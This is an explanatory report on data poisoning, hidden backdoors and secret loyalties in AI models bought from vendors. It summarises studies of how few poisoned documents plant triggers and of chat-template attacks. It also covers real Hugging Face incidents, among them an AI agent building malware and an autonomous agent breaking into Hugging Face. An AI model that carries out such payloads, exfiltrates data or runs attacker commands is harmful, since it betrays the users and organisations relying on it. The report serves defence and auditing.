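# Data poisoning and hidden backdoors in AI models bought from vendors

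## What does a buyer receive, and what could be hidden in it?

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into the data an AI model learns from, in order to change what it learns. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into a model and that appears only under a condition they chose. Both matter to anyone who uses a model that somebody else made. Nearly every organisation that uses AI rents, buys or downloads a model, because training a capable one from scratch costs millions of dollars. The supplier has usually built that model from parts that came from other suppliers.

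A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of weights and code, according to a February 2026 Microsoft post on detecting backdoors. The weights are large tables of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. The code uses those numbers to produce answers. A reviewer can read the code line by line, but nobody can find a rule such as "refuse this request" by reading the weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that poisoned training data can skew a model without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system. A buyer therefore has to judge a model by how it behaves, where it came from and who handled it on the way.

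### From raw text to a working product

The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, publishes its whole process. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then another 50 to 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, which will continue any text but makes a poor assistant.

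Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable one. The developer gives the model sample answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, then tasks where good work earns a reward. This stage is much smaller than pretraining. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 9 of the 56 days of work on a cluster of 1,024 chips.

Another company can then train the model further on its own smaller dataset, such as insurance claims or reviewed code. The result is called a fine-tune. Often the company leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour when loaded alongside it. The most common type of adapter is called LoRA.

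Next, someone packages the model's weights into files with a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a chat template, a short script that formats each prompt before the model reads it. Many packagers also quantise the weights, rounding the numbers so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, note that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave the quantising to volunteers, so the file a user runs often comes from a third party. In April 2026 they counted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a popular packaged format, on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Finally, a host runs the model on its servers and sells access to it.

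NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI (2025) that several organisations often carry out these steps. Suppose a small firm sells a coding assistant. It downloaded the weights from a developer, fine-tuned them on a data company's dataset, and runs the model on servers rented from a cloud provider. The developer had pretrained the model on web pages and code from millions of people, and used contractors to write or rate sample answers. The customer has a contract only with the firm that sells the assistant.

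### What is on sale

A customer of a hosted model can only send prompts and receive answers. It holds no copy of the model, and the host can replace or reconfigure the model between requests. A customer that downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines and keep it unchanged indefinitely. A fine-tune usually also arrives as downloadable weights, but two parties have trained it. An adapter is a much smaller download and is useless without the base model it was made for. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, warn that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without altering the base weights. A buyer may instead receive a dataset and use it to train or fine-tune a model itself.

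Model weights seldom come with an account of what went into them. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for pretraining disclosure. Of the 27 releases that offered weights but little else, 23 stated the size of the training data, and one met the criterion for naming public datasets. None gave access to the training code or enough information to reconstruct the data. This is partly because Islam and Zaman put the 14 releases with open data and code in a separate group. That grouping less easily explains why disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, and rose in 6. A buyer satisfied with one version's documentation should not assume that the next version's will match it.

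Some developers release more. Olmo 3 came with its training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent model whose developers released checkpoints from every major training stage, along with the data mixtures and training code.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

Suppose one of the coding assistant's customers does work for a bank called Larkfield. The assistant writes sound code for its other customers. When a prompt mentions Larkfield, it writes code that looks just as good but doesn't check whether the logged-in user has permission to see an account. The hidden behaviour as a whole is the backdoor. The name "Larkfield" is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor, and the insecure code is the payload, what the model produces when the trigger appears.

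A trigger can be a phrase, a date, a topic, a style of writing or a combination of these. Banerjee and Aarne describe one that requires two signals at once, such as American coding conventions and a particular company's name, so that it stays dormant in a developer's own tests. In a separate essay, Dave Banerjee describes a trade-off between how widely a trigger fires and how easy it is to hide. A trigger that fires on all American code would do damage everywhere, so somebody would probably notice it before release. An obscure string such as "var_47" is easy to hide but affects only code that contains it, unless the attacker can plant the string there. A customer's name is a dangerous compromise because it appears constantly in the victim's work and almost never in anyone else's testing, and the attacker doesn't have to plant it.

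Payloads vary just as widely. A model might give bad medical advice, drop its safety rules for anyone who knows the password, or leak confidential text. It might also serve someone's interests more generally, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a secret loyalty. According to a summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the term covers any model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing it. A narrow secret loyalty, with one trigger and one fixed action, is hard to tell from an ordinary backdoor. A broad one has no fixed trigger, and the model judges for itself when and how to help. For example, an assistant loyal to a competitor of Larkfield might weaken the bank's code one day and talk its engineers out of a good design the next.

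### Four kinds of sabotage

Malicious code in the model files is the most familiar danger. Some file formats can carry program code along with the model's weights, and that code runs as soon as someone loads the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, also warns of malware hidden among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. Such code targets the buyer's computer, and the model's answers may still be good. Malware scanning and file formats that cannot carry executable code address much of this danger.

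Sabotage can also be hidden in the templates and settings around the model. A chat template is a working program, so it can check the prompt for "Larkfield" and, if the word is there, add an instruction to leave out the permission check. Fogel and colleagues showed that fewer than ten added lines are enough, in templates that may run to hundreds. The weights are unchanged, so inspecting them alone would reveal nothing wrong. An attacker could also tamper with the tokenizer or, on a hosted service, with the standing instruction that the host adds to every prompt.

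A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because there is no suspicious line of code to read. Microsoft describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, to do a particular thing when a trigger appears in its input. An attacker can plant it by poisoning someone else's training data or by training the model directly on poisoned examples.

The last possibility has no trigger. Somebody makes the model worse across the board, or gives it a consistent slant, such as a habit of recommending one supplier's products. Banerjee and Aarne consider this easier to detect than a backdoor, since the behaviour shows up whenever anyone tests for it. That is true of a crude slant, but Banerjee's essay concedes that sabotage can hurt performance in real use without lowering benchmark scores, and that a visible drop may be hard to trace to its cause. For example, a model deliberately made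 slightly careless about security everywhere looks much like one that is careless by accident.

### Who could have done it

The vendor has the most power. It controls the training, the packaging and the evidence the buyer sees, so its records are weak evidence if the vendor itself is the suspect. An insider can use part of that power without the company's knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne stress that an employee can study the filters that screen training data and write poisoned data that passes them, and that post-training data probably gets less scrutiny than text from the web. An insider with access to the servers can instead replace the finished weights with a sabotaged copy. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly worried about executives, who can often override security controls.

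Contractors and data suppliers see less of the process. A contractor who writes sample answers or rates the model's output handles only part of the data, but that part directly shapes the model's behaviour. A data supplier may sell poisoned data knowingly or in good faith. According to NIST, a supplier could do so unknowingly when a dataset is a list of web addresses, because an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve.

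An outsider can poison a model without access to anyone's systems, by publishing text or code where developers may collect it for training. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the outsider cannot know whether the poison will survive filtering or have the intended effect. How much poison is needed has to be found by experiment. An impostor downloads a respected model, alters it and republishes it, perhaps as a convenient quantised version. This is more likely to work, because the impostor only has to persuade people to download the copy. High download counts help, since many users take them as a sign of safety.

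Any of these people may be working for someone else. Banerjee and Aarne think governments are the most likely attackers, because governments have strong strategic motives, ample resources and a record of similar operations against other critical technologies. They largely dismiss ordinary criminals because they think the effort outweighs the profit. But they are writing about the most advanced developers. Editing a template and uploading the file takes little skill or money, so a buyer of downloaded models has less reason to rule criminals out.

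### What each level of access allows

A buyer can find more evidence of a backdoor if it has the training data as well as the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models trained to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when talking to users who already held extreme views. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through conversation alone. None worked on any of the models, even when the auditor knew which kind of user triggered it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in at most 17 per cent of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. A second model, asked to rate random training conversations for signs of trouble, identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though false alarms increased as that share fell.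 The poisoned examples openly encouraged extremism, which made them easier to spot than a missing permission check would be.

The levels in the table are cumulative, and each assumes that what the buyer received is genuine. Most buyers are at level 1 or 2. Level 3 helps only as far as the base model is trustworthy, because comparing a fine-tune with its base can expose what the fine-tuner did but not a backdoor that was already in the base. Level 4 allows an expensive check that Banerjee proposes, in which the buyer runs the entire training dataset through the finished model and watches for misbehaviour, since the trigger should be somewhere in the data. This works only if nobody removed the poison before handing the data over, and the buyer may need some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. A buyer who fine-tunes a model on a purchased dataset can inspect that data directly, but still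 depends on what the base model's maker disclosed.

| Level | What the buyer has | Checks this adds | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service only | Test with prompts; repeat the tests over time to notice changes; monitor answers in use | The weights, the template and settings, and proof of which model is answering |
| 2 | Weights and accompanying files | Scan files for malicious code; read the template and settings; scan the weights for backdoors; test in private on a fixed version | What the model looked like before anyone tampered with it |
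| 3 | Weights and a trusted base model | Compare the two models' weights, files and answers to find what changed | Sabotage already present in the base model |
| 4 | Training data as well | Search the data for poison; run the data back through the model to look for a trigger | Proof that this data, and no other, produced the model |
| 5 | Training records as well (code, logs, checkpoints, signed statements) | Check that the data and code lead to these weights; repeat parts of the training; find the stage at which a behaviour appeared | Poison that nobody recognises, and records falsified by the people who kept them |

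## How does poisoned training data create a backdoor, and how much does it take?

Training adjusts a model's weights a little at a time so that it gets better at predicting the next token of each example. The model learns whatever patterns help it do this.

Suppose somebody fine-tunes the coding assistant on 20,000 samples of good code, each with a permission check where one belongs, and 200 samples that mention Larkfield and leave the check out. A model that always wrote the check would predict those 200 samples badly. The model can fit both groups by leaving out the check only when "Larkfield" appears. This is the conditional instruction that Microsoft describes. Language models commonly learn conditions like this, and the same process teaches them to answer in French when the question is in French.

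The model's other behaviour hardly changes, because the 20,000 clean samples keep reinforcing it. Those samples also do little to weaken the planted rule, since none of them mentions Larkfield. This plausibly explains why a small amount of poisoned data can work in a very large dataset, where almost none of the clean data contradicts it.

Researchers usually report two numbers for a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the payload. The false-trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero, so that nobody discovers the payload by accident.

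### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the bigger models were trained on far more clean data. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens.

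The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write nonsense after seeing the trigger. Anthropic explains that the team chose this payload partly because it shows up as soon as pretraining ends. Researchers can reliably measure a payload such as vulnerable code only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

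The team gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the text it generated next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is very high for gibberish. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, while 100 documents failed to create a backdoor at any size. The backdoor tended to appear after a model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, somewhere between 100 and 250, regardless of how much clean text it had trained on.

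The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data that is for each model size, if the model is trained on the standard amount of text. The last column gives the number of documents of that length an attacker would need to make up 0.1 per cent of the data, the share some earlier research assumed an attacker could control.

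| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% (1 token in 29,000) | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% (1 token in 95,000) | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% (1 token in 333,000) | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% (1 token in 619,000) | about 155,000 |

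Souly and colleagues then tested whether the pattern was limited to backdoors that produce gibberish. They trained a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training.

Fine-tuning gave the same result. The researchers planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. They did this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For Llama, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. The backdoored Llama model scored about as well as a clean one on standard benchmarks, and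 phrases that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor.

### Why a count matters more than a percentage

If attackers need a fixed number of documents, a vast training set does not protect a model by diluting the poison, even if a vendor tells buyers that it does. The same 250 documents work on the small model and the large one, and a vendor that collects more text gives an attacker more places to put them. Dilution would be a good defense if attackers needed a fixed percentage of the data, because they would then have to get about 155,000 documents into the 13-billion-parameter model's training set.

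When the number of poisoned documents stays fixed as the dataset grows, they also become harder to find. Someone who read a random million tokens (about eight novels) from the 260-billion-token dataset would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing any of the 250 documents.

Someone with 250 web pages can't necessarily poison a commercial model. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting particular pages into a particular developer's dataset, rather than producing enough of them, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. This is a fair point about outsiders, but it is much less reassuring about a data supplier or an employee, who can put documents into the dataset directly.

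### From gibberish to a harmful command

The study has clear limits. Its backdoor makes a model write nonsense, which is a nuisance that the user notices at once. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety rules. The models were also modest in size. The Olmo 3 developers used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, more than 20 times the study's largest dataset, and the study does not show whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

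The backdoor weakened slowly when Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching model on clean text alone. How fast its success rate fell depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier data, but they had only three cases and drew no rule from them. They also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, which every commercial assistant undergoes. The 2024 Sleeper Agents study had shown backdoors surviving safety training, but its researchers planted them after pretraining.

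A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful payload from start to finish. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which they had poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent, which could run commands on the user's computer as well as write text. The payload was a command to download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

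One of their triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths would occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, much as "Larkfield" would in the bank's code. On 92.7 per cent of prompts with this trigger, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The rate for a single attempt would be lower, but an agent in daily use gets many attempts. Paths that were not in the poisoned documents worked as well as those that were, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths. Success rose steeply with model size, from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 51.9 per cent for the middle one. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of answers, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

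So clean post-training doesn't reliably remove what a model picked up in pretraining, and a vendor that vouches only for its own post-training data hasn't vouched for most of the model's training data. But the poison here, 0.1 per cent of the dataset, came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250-document study. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens, the agent produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, which had averaged only 10.5 per cent even with the full 100 million tokens. They didn't test the company-name trigger with so little poison. It is still not known how few poisoned documents in pretraining would create a reliable, harmful backdoor.

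### Three ways to poison an agent

Developers often fine-tune agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did during a task. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, attacked this process at three points: the fine-tuning data, the environment where developers collect traces, and the base model. They used two common benchmarks: τ-Bench, where an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline by calling software tools, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites. Every attack aimed to make the agent send the user's personal details or current task to an outside server.

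An attacker can slip poisoned traces into a fine-tuning dataset that a developer buys or downloads. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a plain-language account by ServiceNow, which did much of the research, gives the example of someone contributing them to an open-source dataset that developers trust. On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues mixed poisoned traces with about 4,000 clean ones. Forty had no effect, 80 caused a leak in 1 per cent of tasks, and 100 caused one in 97 per cent. Because the threshold is so sharp, removing half the poisoned traces might eliminate the backdoor or hardly weaken it, depending on how many there were to begin with.

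The threshold was higher on WebArena, where 225 poisoned samples among about 45,000 were the fewest to have any effect, and 454 raised the attack's success rate to 99 per cent. The "near-constant number" therefore seems to hold within one experimental set-up but not across tasks, and a buyer should not treat 250 as a safety limit. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces on τ-Bench, a 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in 47 per cent of tasks, while models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters did so in more than 99 per cent.

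An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the training dataset by poisoning the environment in which the data is collected. To save money, many developers let a powerful "teacher" model collect traces (records of its actions) unsupervised, then train a smaller model on them. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can hide an instruction there. If the teacher follows it, the resulting misbehaviour becomes a training example for the smaller model. Poisoned traces made up 5 per cent of the data that Boisvert and colleagues collected this way for τ-Bench and 2.3 per cent for WebArena. After training, the hidden instruction worked on the smaller model in 100 per cent of τ-Bench tasks and about 92 per cent of WebArena tasks.

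However, the smaller model was already vulnerable before any training on poisoned traces. The same hidden instruction had worked on it 17 per cent of the time on τ-Bench and 41 per cent on WebArena, and the poisoning made it work dependably. The instruction itself was the trigger in this experiment, so the attacker would still have to place it somewhere the finished agent would read it.

**The base model.** The attacker publishes a model that already contains a backdoor, and an unsuspecting developer fine-tunes it on clean data. When Boisvert and colleagues tested this, thousands of clean examples did not remove the backdoor. Its success rate stayed above 90 per cent on τ-Bench and at 100 per cent on WebArena, even though the WebArena developer used a clean version of the same dataset that the attacker had poisoned. However, they had planted these backdoors at high poison rates, 50 per cent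 for τ-Bench and 25 per cent for WebArena. A backdoor planted at a lower rate might not last as well, and they did not test one.

Agents trained on the poisoned data completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, and far more than the same models before fine-tuning. A buyer comparing products by benchmark scores could easily prefer a poisoned agent to a clean one with less training. All three attacks used a crude payload, a call to an outside server that a network monitor might notice. The experiments don't show whether a few hundred traces could teach an agent a subtler behavior, such as adding flaws tailored to each customer's code.

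### Coding agents in 2026

Coding agents are an attractive target because they can usually read files and run commands with the user's permissions. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can cause an agent to run an attacker's code. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), who include three of the same researchers, describe an experiment in *Kerkoporta* in which the attack took two stages of training. They conclude that backdooring a coding agent is more complex than backdooring a chatbot.

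Syros and colleagues fine-tuned models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean examples of solved coding tasks, plus poisoned examples. Each backdoor deleted the user's files, leaked every command the user typed, or gave the attacker remote access to the machine. They tested each backdoor on tasks like those in the training data and on five public code repositories that the models had not seen in training. With about 240 poisoned examples, or 10 per cent of the number of clean ones, the leaking backdoor sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never in the new repositories. At 25 per cent, the three backdoors worked in the new repositories between 33 and 63 per cent of the time on average, and at 50 per cent, between 84 and 95 per cent. The backdoors almost never triggered falsely.

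The poisoning also made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have alerted a careful buyer. The researchers then briefly trained them further on clean tasks. The smaller model's score on one benchmark had fallen from 31 to 24 per cent, and it then rose to almost 36. The larger model recovered less completely, partly because it kept running out of time. The backdoor survived in both. The comparison somewhat overstates the smaller model's improvement, because the original model had no extra training, but a buyer would see only the final score.

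The backdoor could also survive a change of software. Syros and colleagues built the poisoned examples with Claude Code, one of several programs that give a model tools and run its commands. The leaking backdoor still worked between 37 and 77 per cent of the time in two other such programs. A buyer who runs a downloaded model inside its own trusted software is therefore not isolated from the model's maker.

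An experiment by the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear seems at first to contradict these numbers. According to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"), Paxton-Fear needed only ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared on new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas, and larger models were easier to corrupt than small ones.

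However, Antipov mentions no trigger and gives no success rate. The model may have written flawed code for everyone, which is probably easier to teach than writing it only in response to a trigger, and certainly easier to catch. The experiment is good evidence that sabotaging a model takes little data, but much weaker evidence that ten examples can plant a backdoor that stays hidden.

Other demonstrations support a similar conclusion about cost and effort. Goldberg, in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, describes how the company Chaos Labs trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to steal passwords and the session record whenever a user typed "summarize today's meetings". An office worker might type that every morning, so the attacker would never have to deliver the trigger. Goldberg shows the attack working but doesn't report how often it succeeded or misfired, and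 concedes that the model behaved only "relatively" normally the rest of the time. Antipov also describes a model, built by David Kaplan of the company Origin, whose trigger was a whole topic. It used an email tool to leak data when it worked on drug development. In October 2026, the security firm Pillar Security announced another backdoor for open-weight models, BadEngram, as reported in The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026).

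How reassuring these numbers are depends on whom the buyer suspects. An outsider who has to add examples to someone else's dataset unnoticed would find it much harder to place 1,200 than 100. A vendor, or an impostor republishing a popular model, controls the whole fine-tuning run and can use as much poisoned data as it likes. It may not need any. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside the model. Searching the model's training data would not reveal such a backdoor.

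## Have sabotaged models reached real users?

Sabotaged models have reached real users, though the clearest cases involve malicious programs and altered chat templates, which a person can find by reading the files. Such models have been downloaded thousands of times from Hugging Face, but not every download leads to an infection, and the number of victims is unknown. Nobody appears to have publicly established that a named vendor released a model with a deliberate backdoor in its weights.

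### Malware disguised as models

Several attacks have relied on pickle, one of the file formats that can carry code along with a model. In 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that used pickle to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. It named the technique "nullifAI". Hugging Face's scanners flagged neither model, according to heise online's news report *Hugging Face*. Whoever made the files had compressed them in an unusual format and corrupted the data just after the malicious code. The code could still run, but the scanners couldn't analyse the damaged files. The models looked like a test of the method, so they may have had no victims.

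An attacker can also upload malware disguised as a model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that was presented as a language model but contained no weights. It had 108 downloads in three days. Every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

The fake OpenAI "privacy filter" of May 2026 had a far bigger reported audience. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), somebody copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word and added an instruction to run an accompanying script. On Windows, the script secretly downloaded a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under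 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks both numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names looked automatically generated. Attackers can fake popularity, so it is not a reliable sign that a model is safe.

In November 2026 the security firm JFrog traced a fake Llama model to an AI agent that somebody was using to build and test malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The model stole passwords and keys from any machine that loaded it and allowed it to run its own code. The agent tested the model on itself and published its own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second fake, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

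It is hard to say how common sabotaged model files are. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security firm Protect AI has flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Silicon Sands News, an investor newsletter, sensibly treats these issues as leads to investigate, because many unsafe-looking files have innocent explanations.

### How an altered template works

Unlike the attacks above, which target the user's computer, an altered chat template changes the model's answers. In a February 2026 paper, Fogel and colleagues edited the templates of 18 models so that the phrase "please answer precisely" added a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. The phrase cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90 to 15 per cent. Without it, the models did about as well as before. The errors were hard to spot. One model, for example, said that Nikola Tesla's father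 had wanted his son to become a doctor, when he had actually wanted him to become a priest.

The researchers also gave a shopping agent a poisoned model that was triggered when a payment form appeared. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase normally. The attack works because developers train models to give special weight to instructions from whoever runs the system, and the template presents the attacker's text as one of those instructions. Defences that look for malicious instructions in web pages or user messages never examine that text. One defence reduced the attack's success on one model but also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

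Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, whose automated scans raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, but neither had committed to a fix by publication.

A buyer can extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the developer's official one. This takes little effort, but many organisations edit templates for good reasons, so a difference does not prove sabotage. Reading the template on the model's web page is not enough. Pillar Security, where two of the paper's authors work, had earlier warned that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the download contains a different one.

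For a while, template poisoning seemed to be a theoretical danger. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson surveyed about 157,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. Removing duplicates left about 50 distinct templates worth reading, and Hodgkinson found nothing malicious in them. The paper described the attack as "plausible but currently unexploited".

### The Malspark scan

By November, attackers were exploiting it. On 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) that five contained malicious models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day. All five were GGUF files advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for models altered to remove their refusals.

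An account called timdedid had published three of them. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and was part of an agent with permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done.

The other two, from an account called Mir2k, combined an altered template with a hidden program. A GGUF file's header records where the model's weights begin and end, and the software that runs the model ignores anything after them. Mir2k put a Windows trojan there that could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Loading the model did not start the trojan. Instead, the altered template made the model begin every answer with a command that would extract and start it if the user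 copied the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line.

Mir2k uploaded the trojan first and the altered templates later. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the files contained the trojan when they first appeared, but their templates were clean. Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* ("Trojans in GGUF models on Hugging Face", 2026) dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November and the altered templates to 26 November.

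A buyer who read the templates on the 24th would therefore have approved both models. If the buyer's servers downloaded the latest version by name two days later, they would have received the one with the malicious command. A check for extra data after the weights would have revealed the trojan on the first day, but ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

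Buyers can guard against the later change by recording the version they checked and its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), and using only that copy. They have to repeat the checks for every update. A buyer who had kept the version of 24 November would still have had the trojan on disk, but not the command that started it. Cornelißen points out that a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed, and that the file may have been harmful from the beginning.

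The 2,428 downloads do not mean 2,428 victims, despite the headline of Malspark's report. Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of them, and some of those downloads came before the template changed. After the change, the user still had to run the command. But the total kept rising, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at 2,807 by 28 November, around the time Hugging Face disabled the repositories. A day later, a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another popular source of models, where it had 173 downloads.

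The scan's figure of five in 3.27 million is not an estimate of how many models are sabotaged. The scan covered what was on Hugging Face on one day, so it missed anything the site had already removed, including the fake models that JFrog had reported two days earlier. It also covered only model repositories. In December, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported malware lures in 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which are small hosted web apps. An attacker who expects a template scan can also disguise the trigger, for example by encoding it.

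Malspark looked for suspicious templates and for data hidden after the weights. It could not tell whether a model had learned a harmful rule in training. Its free tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild an infected file without the trojan but leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

These attackers all uploaded their own files. Someone who controlled Hugging Face itself could also replace models that trusted developers had uploaded. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into the company's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, then stole credentials and spread to other internal systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed its own models' involvement.

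Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said it had verified that its own software packages were clean. That is the best available answer, but it comes from the company that suffered the breach and depends on what its records captured. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls the later results "bounded findings", because finding no unauthorised package doesn't show that the intruder was unable to make changes. A buyer who recorded a model's hash before July can check that model independently by downloading the same version again and comparing the hashes.

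### Backdoors in the weights

In August 2026 the newsletter Silicon Sands News wrote that no public evidence established a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. No confirmed case seems to have emerged since, from a Chinese vendor or any other. A newsletter is a modest source for such a broad claim, but a proven case would have been major news.

One explanation is that this kind of sabotage is rare. A thief who wants passwords can upload a fake model in an afternoon without training a backdoor. A vendor has a lot to lose if anyone finds a backdoor in its model, and it can't withdraw the evidence once the weights are public. Researchers can keep testing copies for years with methods that didn't exist at release.

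The other explanation is that backdoored weights have reached users and nobody has noticed. Researchers found the trojan and the altered templates because they could search millions of files for them at once. They have no comparable way to search the weights, and the victim of a narrowly targeted backdoor might see only what looks like an ordinary bug.

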